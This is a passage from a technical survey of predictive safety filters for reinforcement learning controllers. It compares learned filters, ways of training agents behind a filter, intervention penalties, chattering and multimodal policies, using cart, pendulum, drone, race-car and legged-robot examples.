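V(x) = max{ h(x),  min{ l(x),  min over u, max over d of V(x⁺) } }
```

V(x) is zero or negative if x satisfies the constraints and either lies in the terminal set or has an action u that, for every disturbance d, leads to another state where V is zero or negative. One network learns to choose u, a second learns to choose the most harmful d, and a third estimates V.

Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this training converges, but the proof doesn't extend to neural networks. The filter therefore doesn't trust the learned V. At every step, it does the following:

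1. It simulates the agent's action followed by the learned policy.
2. It searches for feedback gains that keep the real machine close to this path, and computes the worst outcome over all disturbances within the bound.
3. If the worst outcome is safe, it applies the agent's action and stores the path with its gains. Otherwise, it follows the last path that passed, and after that the terminal controller.

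Because the path is fixed, the second step is a convex problem, which solvers handle reliably. Robust MPC is harder because it has to choose the path and the gains together. Li and colleagues prove that if the first check succeeds, the state constraints hold at every later step. This result relies on the disturbance bound and a bound on the model's curvature. It holds however badly the network has learned, and a poor network only makes the filter reject more actions.

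They tested the check on the pendulum from 2,400 starting states. The certified set was very close to the largest possible one. With the same check, a policy trained to reach the terminal set as fast as possible, as Bastani and colleagues train theirs, gave a much smaller set. The check took 0.14 s on average and 0.26 s at most. On average, it was about 36 times faster than the robust MPC method (they state 40 to 50 times in the text), but it still took almost three times as long as the 0.05 s time step.

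The learned policy, not an agent, supplied the first action in each starting state of this test, so the certified set shows where at least one action passes. How often the filter would reject an agent's actions remains untested.

### A network in place of the predictive barrier function

Didier and Zeilinger replace more of the optimisation. They train a network ĥ to approximate the predictive control barrier function, which measures how much constraint violation the best plan from a state would need. The long plans are necessary only to produce the training data. Online, the filter looks one step ahead:

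1. If the agent's action leads to a state where ĥ is zero or negative, apply it.
2. Otherwise, find the largest decrease in ĥ that any action can achieve in one step.
3. Apply the action closest to the proposal that achieves at least a chosen fraction of that decrease.

The original function is zero throughout the safe set, so any small positive error by the network makes a safe state look unsafe. Didier and Zeilinger therefore extended the function to negative values inside the set, where it measures how much room the best plan leaves. They tested the extension by training two deliberately undersized networks for a linear pendulum. Inside the safe set, the network without the extension changed actions 9.3 times as much as the original filter did, and the network with it changed them 3.5 times as much. Requiring only a fifth of the largest decrease reduced these figures to 1.9 and 1.35.

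On the miniature race car, solving the two original optimisation problems took 500 ms, whereas approving a safe action took 0.26 ms and correcting an unsafe one took 37 ms. The correction time is still longer than the car's 20 ms time step, so the filter would be too late whenever it has to correct an action. In simulated runs of 1.4 s, the car avoided all nine obstacles from each of five starting positions. Collecting about 18 million labelled states took 36 hours on 48 processor cores. The labels hold for only one arrangement of obstacles, so moving an obstacle would require new data.

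Didier and Zeilinger prove that if the network's largest error is small enough, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set and stays there. This guarantee allows small constraint violations and requires the network to be accurate everywhere in the region. For the race car, they report only an average error on validation data, which doesn't bound the largest error. The single network evaluation in step 1 is the weakest point, because an error of the wrong sign there lets an unsafe action through without further checks.

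### Learning the quadratic program itself

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the form of the optimisation but learn its contents. For a linear model, the predictive filter is a quadratic program whose constraints can be written as

```
H y + W x + b ≥ 0
```

where y contains the planned actions and x is the measured state. Normally the designer derives H, W and b from the model. Yin and colleagues instead let a reinforcement learning algorithm adjust them by trial and error. Its reward penalises constraint violations and changes to the proposed action, and adds a bonus when the filter leaves the action almost unchanged. The learned program can be small, with four variables and 30 constraints in their tests, and ten solver iterations are usually enough.

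After training, a certificate can show that the filter keeps the state within a chosen set whatever action the agent proposes. A counterexample would be a state in the set and a proposed action for which the filter's output takes the state out of the set. The search for one becomes a single large nonconvex problem when the filter's output is represented by the optimality conditions of its quadratic program. A convex relaxation of this problem can prove that no counterexample exists, but it may be inconclusive.

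The certificate needs an exact linear model, although the training doesn't. It also assumes the solver runs until it converges, not for ten iterations. The search skips states where the learned program has no solution and doesn't check whether the returned action is within the motor's limits, so a designer would have to verify those states and the limits separately. Yin and colleagues report no computed certificate for any of their filters, so the evidence for safety is experimental.

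They ran 100 episodes per setting on three simulated systems. The table shows the results for a cart that balances a pole, when the proposed actions contained strong noise (level 5 on their scale):

| Filter | Fixed target: steps in violation | Fixed target: total change to actions | Moving target: steps in violation | Moving target: total change to actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | – | 23.3% | – |
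| Predictive filter | 0% | 175 | 68.1% | 693 |
| Ordinary learned network | 7.4% | 258 | 0% | 1,220 |
| Learned quadratic program | 0% | 164 | 0% | 189 |

The learned filter had no violations in any reported setting. With little or no noise, however, the predictive filter changed the actions far less, so the learned filter intervenes less only when the proposed actions are dangerous.

The comparison is weaker evidence about predictive filters in general. With a moving target, the baseline caused almost three times as many violations as no filter. It used a linearised model without margins for its error, and at higher noise its optimisation became infeasible. This also happened on a purely linear system, so either a condition for recursive feasibility was missing or the solver failed. Yin and colleagues describe no fallback for such cases, so a properly built robust filter might have done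 much better.

Computation was measured in arithmetic operations per step, not in time. On the cart-pole system, the learned program needed about 60,000 operations and the predictive filter 2.2 million. A processor that performs a billion operations per second would finish the 2.2 million in about 2 ms, so the saving matters mainly for very small processors or very short time steps.

### Choosing a filter

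If one simple manoeuvre is close to the best escape from every state, as full braking is for the cart, a designer gains little by optimising the whole plan. Optimisation is worth its run time when the best escape depends on the situation, for example when a car can pass an obstacle on either side.

A designer can also combine the backup policy with online optimisation without losing plan quality. If the agent's action followed by the backup policy passes the check, the simulated path is already a valid plan with zero deviation from the proposal. No optimiser can improve on that, so optimisation is needed only when the check fails. For the cart with full braking, the filter would skip the optimisation at 1 m and 2 m/s and run it at 4 m to find +0.71. If there are disturbances, the simulation must use the same tightened constraints as the filter. Combining the methods reduces the average computation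 time per step but not the longest, so the filter still needs its fallback for missed deadlines.

The strength of a learned filter's proof depends on what the network does. In the filter by Li and colleagues, the network only generates a candidate path, which a separate calculation must confirm. In the race car's filter, the network's output determines what is safe, so the guarantee depends on the network's largest error. For an ordinary network, testing a finite set of states cannot establish that error. Schoellig and colleagues list robustness margins and projection onto safe actions as ways to keep constraints satisfied when a learned policy approximates MPC. Projection still requires an online calculation, and a margin requires a justified bound on the network's error. A filter that relies on the network alone is therefore easiest to defend where an occasional small violation is acceptable.

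## Training and running a reinforcement learning agent behind the filter

A filter changes the machine that the agent learns to control. If the agent proposes u_RL, the machine moves to

```
x⁺ = f(x, filter(x, u_RL))
```

Different proposals can have the same effect in this "safe system" (Wabersich and Zeilinger's term). When the cart is at 5 m and moving at 3 m/s without disturbances, the five-step filter changes every proposal above −0.80 to −0.80, so nine tenths of the action range leads to the same next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

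Most learning algorithms assume that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A filter that falls back on an old plan breaks this assumption, because the applied action then depends on when the optimisation last succeeded. If the filter falls back often, the designer can add the number of steps since the last success to the agent's observations.

### Storing the proposed or the applied action

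A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from records of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. With a safety filter, the recorded action can be either the one the agent proposed or the one the filter applied.

On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only from the current policy's own choices. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that these algorithms need the proposed action. They make the actions the policy sampled more or less likely, so recording a different action distorts the update. Suppose the policy proposes actions around +0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the filter applies −0.80. That action is more than four standard deviations from the policy's mean. In a basic policy-gradient update, it would shift the mean more than four times as far as an action one standard deviation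 away.

Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they can train on either the action the agent proposed or the one the filter applied. If the applied action is stored, the agent learns from the filter as it would from an expert. These records describe how the machine responds to the applied action, so they stay valid if the designer later changes the filter's horizon or disturbance bound. But they don't include what follows an unsafe proposal, so the agent has to extrapolate, and if it overestimates the reward for an unsafe action, it keeps proposing that action. Storing the proposed action corrects that error, but the records become outdated when the filter changes. A designer who expects to update the filter can save both actions and decide later which to train on.

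### How the correction affects the gradient

Many algorithms for continuous actions train a *critic*, a network that estimates the future reward q of an action, and adjust the policy in the direction in which q rises. Suppose the cart's reward favours stopping at 9.5 m as soon as possible. At 5 m and 3 m/s, the best action is −1, but proposing +1 has the same result as proposing +0.9 because the filter overrides both. The slope of q is therefore zero there, so following it doesn't move the policy towards harder braking. Random exploration helps only if some proposals fall below −0.80. If proposals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about one in 260 does.

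Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to place the filter in the learning algorithm. The first treats it as part of the environment. The algorithm itself doesn't change, so any convergence guarantee it has still applies, and the critic has to learn the effect of the filter from data. The second makes the filter the last layer of the policy and differentiates through the optimisation:

```
∂q/∂u_RL  =  ∂q/∂u · ∂u/∂u_RL
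```

If one flat constraint with unit normal h is active, the last factor is I − hhᵀ, which removes the part of the gradient that points across the constraint. For example, if a robot's first action component may not exceed 0.2, the filter changes the proposal (1, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.3). The gradient can still improve the second component, but it is zero for the first. The cart has only one action component, so its whole gradient is zero when the constraint is active.

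Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. Training differs because a critic only approximates the flat region, while differentiating through the filter gives a gradient of exactly zero there. In their experiments, aliasing harmed the second approach more, but with suitable remedies that approach could match or outperform the first. These experiments used robust control-invariant sets, not MPC, to define the safe actions. The analysis assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, which may not hold if a car can pass an obstacle on either side. Treating a predictive filter as part of the environment is the simpler starting point because it needs no derivatives from the solver.

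### Penalising interventions

A penalty on the correction gives the agent a gradient again:

```
reward for training  =  task reward − α ‖u_RL − u‖²
```

At 5 m and 3 m/s, the penalty is 3.24α for proposing +1 and 0.64α for proposing 0, so the agent learns to move its proposals towards −0.80. A constant penalty for each intervention gives no such direction because it is the same for +1 and −0.79. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work by Markgraf and Althoff (2023), in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with constant penalties or none. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalizing the squared correction.

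In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because an agent can avoid it without changing the machine's path by proposing the action the filter would have applied. But if an agent explores with random noise and aims at −0.80, about half of its proposals cross the limit, so it learns to aim lower. A large α therefore makes the agent more cautious than the filter requires. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that no value of α guarantees that the trained policy proposes only safe actions.

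The designer can also compute the penalty without applying the correction. The agent then receives the penalty before it violates any constraint, and the size of the correction measures how unsafe its proposed action was. But the machine can still crash, so this version should be used in a simulator.

### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

Training with the filter keeps the machine safe while the agent learns, provided that each episode starts in a safe state. A state can satisfy the constraints and still make a later violation unavoidable. If episodes start at random positions between 0 and 10 m and speeds between 0 and 5 m/s, for example, the cart can't avoid the wall in about 40% of them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore draw starting states until the filter finds a plan. Training with the filter also lets the agent learn on the system it will later control, including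 the filter's corrections.

Adding the filter after training saves computation and works with existing policies. At 80 ms per optimisation, filtering 200,000 training steps adds 4.4 hours, and many agents need millions of steps.

In Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum swing-up, the agent trained with the filter and succeeded after eight episodes without a violation. It learned only the step at which the motor torque switched from −0.6 to +0.6 N m, and its score was the distance between the final angle and upright. The success also depended on the filter, because this policy cannot hold the pendulum at the top by itself. Above about 125 degrees, a torque of +0.6 N m is stronger than gravity, so the pendulum accelerates past upright unless the filter brakes it.

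Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested PPO-trained agents in simulation and on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. The filter used robust nonlinear MPC, and the drone had to follow a reference path within position limits. An agent trained without the filter followed the path poorly once the filter was active. An agent trained with the filter and α = 1 flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path. The researchers also report faster learning and no violations during training.

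A larger comparison followed in 2026, with a learned control barrier function as the filter instead of MPC. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, had four-legged robots compete to reach a touchdown line. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They trained one set of agents with the filter and four sets with other safe-learning methods, then also ran those four with the same filter added afterwards. Each figure is an average over five training seeds and 31,200 simulated games. Arrows show the change when they added the filter:

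| Training method | Symmetric game: won | Symmetric game: no violation | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
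| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training made most agents safer but did little to raise their win rates in the symmetric game. In the attack-and-defence game, three of the four agents won less often, one by 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these agents kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, and the filter kept interrupting them. Their own agents learned to work with the filter by training on the filtered system, without any penalty for interventions.

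About one game in ten still ended in a violation with the filter, so this is evidence about performance, not guarantees. On a real robot with a human opponent, the agent trained with the filter completed its task in 7 of 10 attacks and 7 of 10 defences. The best alternative succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defences, a difference too small to be conclusive.

Eisele and colleagues alternate between training the agent and training a filter that restricts each action with a learned linear constraint, without using MPC. On a cart that balances a pole and a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, this reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with the other methods. The cart failed at most once in each of ten training runs. Much of the filter's training data comes from the current agent's proposed actions with added noise, so the filter may be less reliable for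 a very different agent. A predictive filter doesn't have this limitation because it plans from its model.

### The cost of filtering in return

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not lower the best return a safe agent can achieve, and contrasts this result with the common view that hard constraints impede learning. The proof assumes a *perfect* filter, which blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. The best safe policy passes through such a filter without correction, so its return is still achievable. No filtered policy can do better, because every filtered policy is safe. Wu and colleagues extend the argument to games in which both players use perfect filters.

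A predictive filter usually rejects some safe actions because it can't find a plan for them. For example, the three-step filter that holds the cart to 2 m/s makes a 1 km journey take over eight minutes, although the cart could safely cover the distance and stop in 63 seconds. Training can't recover this lost performance, but a longer horizon or a larger terminal set can.

Part of any measured loss in return comes from the safety constraints themselves. In the experiments by Eisele and colleagues, an agent without safety measures consistently achieved higher returns than all the safe agents, but it could behave unsafely. A fair measure of how much the filter reduces returns would compare the filtered agent with the best safe policy, which is rarely known.

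### Chattering at the boundary

An agent that keeps driving the machine toward a constraint can make the applied action jump back and forth. The filter moves the machine away from the boundary, the agent's next proposal is safe from there but brings the machine back, and the filter intervenes again. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) calls this *chattering* and warns that it can undermine safety and performance. The filter's safety guarantee relies on a model and an error bound, which may be wrong for rapid changes in the action that the designer never tested.

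In the example of the cart and the wall, the cart starts at 4 m and 2 m/s, N = 6, and the agent always proposes +1. The filter applies +0.71, then −1 three times, and then alternates between +0.57 and −0.57. It accelerates the cart first because its objective includes only the correction at the current step.

The multi-step filter adds up the corrections over the first M planned steps:

```
minimise    Σ w_j ‖ π(x_j) − u_j ‖²       j = 0, …, M−1
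```

Here π(x_j) is the action the agent is likely to propose in the planned state x_j, and w_j is a weight. With M = 3 and equal weights, the cart brakes at −0.45, −0.51, −0.38 and −0.27, then more and more gently, and doesn't oscillate. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering by dividing each change in the action by the time step, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. Over the first ten actions, the single-step filter scores 3.5 and the three-step filter 0.2.

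The motion is smoother, but the filter is more restrictive. The cart now comes to rest about 1.07 m before the wall. Far from the wall, its top speed falls from 5 to 3 m/s, because the filter predicts two more proposals of +1 and has to leave room to stop after them. The filter can also change a safe proposal. If the agent proposes +0.5 at 4 m and 2 m/s and the filter predicts that it will repeat this, the filter applies −0.34, although +0.5 alone would be safe. Such a filter therefore isn't perfect in the sense of the theorem above, even with the best terminal set. It also depends on predicting an agent that may explore at random or change during training. A designer should therefore start with a small M and increase it only if chattering appears in the log. Training with the filter can also reduce chattering, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report for their drone.

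### Policies with several distinct good actions

The nearest safe action is a poor choice if the agent had two good options and the filter receives only one of them. Suppose a car can steer left (−1) or right (+1) around an obstacle, and its policy gives 70% probability to the right and 30% to the left, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a parked van blocks the right side so that only actions up to +0.2 are safe, the filter changes +1 to +0.2. That action suits neither manoeuvre, and the car may stop in front of the obstacle.

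Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter the policy's whole distribution. They describe the policy's candidate trajectories as a mixture P of Gaussian distributions, one for each manoeuvre, with mean μ_m, covariance Σ_m and weight α_m. The filter's own output is a very narrow Gaussian Q around its planned trajectory x. The filter minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q departs from P:

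```
KL(Q‖P) = −entropy(Q) − E_Q[ log P ]
```

The width of Q is the same for every plan, so its entropy doesn't affect which plan is best. As Q narrows, the problem becomes

```
minimise    −log Σ α_m N(x; μ_m, Σ_m)
```

subject to the dynamics and the constraints. The order of Q and P matters. This order favours a single likely trajectory, while the reverse would favour a Q that covers all the manoeuvres at once.

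In the steering example, the policy's density at −1 is about 1,300 times the density at +0.2, so the best answer is to steer left. But a solver that starts at +0.2 and moves in small steps may never find it, because the density there rises towards the blocked manoeuvre on the right and every small step to the left lowers the density. Jun and Joa note that their problem is nonconvex and that a good starting guess helps but doesn't guarantee the best solution.

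They tested the filter on a simulated car park of 30 by 20 m with four possible goals. They trained one policy for each goal, without a filter, and combined them into a mixture that favours goals near the car and ahead of it. One baseline filtered only the most likely manoeuvre. The other filtered all four separately and chose the one with the best short-term return. The table shows in how many of 50 runs the car reached a goal within 50 seconds:

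| Filter | Likeliest side blocked, N = 10 | Likeliest side blocked, N = 20 | Open layout, N = 10 | Open layout, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely manoeuvre only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Four manoeuvres separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Whole mixture | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

No filtered car collided, so the outcomes differed in whether the car made progress or stopped. The mixture filter averaged about 80 ms per step with N = 20, within the 100 ms time step, while filtering the manoeuvres separately averaged 237 and 351 ms in the two layouts.

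The filter has no terminal set and no guarantee of recursive feasibility. These tests would hardly reveal this weakness, because the simulated car can stop from full speed in one step, within 30 cm. For a car that needs several seconds to brake, the designer would have to add a terminal set.

Jun and Joa also bound the return J that filtering can cost:

```
J(filtered) ≥ J(policy) − √2 · γ · A / (1−γ)² · √δ
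```

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A is the largest amount by which any single action can be better or worse than the policy's average, and δ is the largest KL divergence between the filtered and the original policy in any state. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of A√δ is about 14,000, so the bound is informative only if δ is tiny. The lemma used in the proof supports a much smaller factor, √2/(1−γ), or about 141.

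More seriously, δ must be finite, but a filter that returns one exact action has an infinite KL divergence from a continuous policy, because the entropy term grows without limit as Q narrows. That term doesn't affect the choice of plan, but it makes the bound useless for the filter in its exact form. With N = 20, the filtered car's measured return averaged 366 with the most likely side blocked and 360 in the open layout, compared with 528 for the unfiltered policy in a car park without obstacles. Part of this loss of almost a third comes from detours that any safe driver would have to make.

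### Whether the filter hides an unsafe policy

An agent that trains behind a filter never crashes, so it may learn to rely on the filter and fail without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The pendulum policy clearly relied on the filter, since only the filter could stop the pendulum at the top. In the ensemble-filter benchmarks described earlier, the filter still altered at least 81% of the drone's actions after training, although the alterations may have been small.

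Wu and colleagues show that agents can learn to work well with a filter, but they don't test those agents with the filter switched off, so it's unclear from their results whether the agents learned to avoid danger or to rely on the filter. Training without a filter didn't produce safe policies. In the symmetric game, the four other methods violated a constraint in 16% to 35% of games before the filter was added.

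The objection rules out using the filter only as a training aid and then removing it without further tests. Some methods phase the filter out during training, and penalizing corrections also reduces the agent's reliance on it, but neither proves that the final policy is safe without the filter. If the filter stays in place permanently, an unsafe proposal is not in itself a failure, because the filter is there to correct it.

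Even with a permanent filter, it matters how much the policy relies on it, because this determines how often the machine operates at the edge of its safe set. A cart that constantly pushes against the wall is vulnerable to any gust above the assumed bound and any missed solver deadline, whereas the same faults do no harm in the middle of the track. Designers can measure reliance by logging the size of the corrections after training and by running the policy in simulation with the filter off. If the unfiltered policy crashes often, they can raise the penalty on corrections and retrain before the machine runs near anything it could damage.
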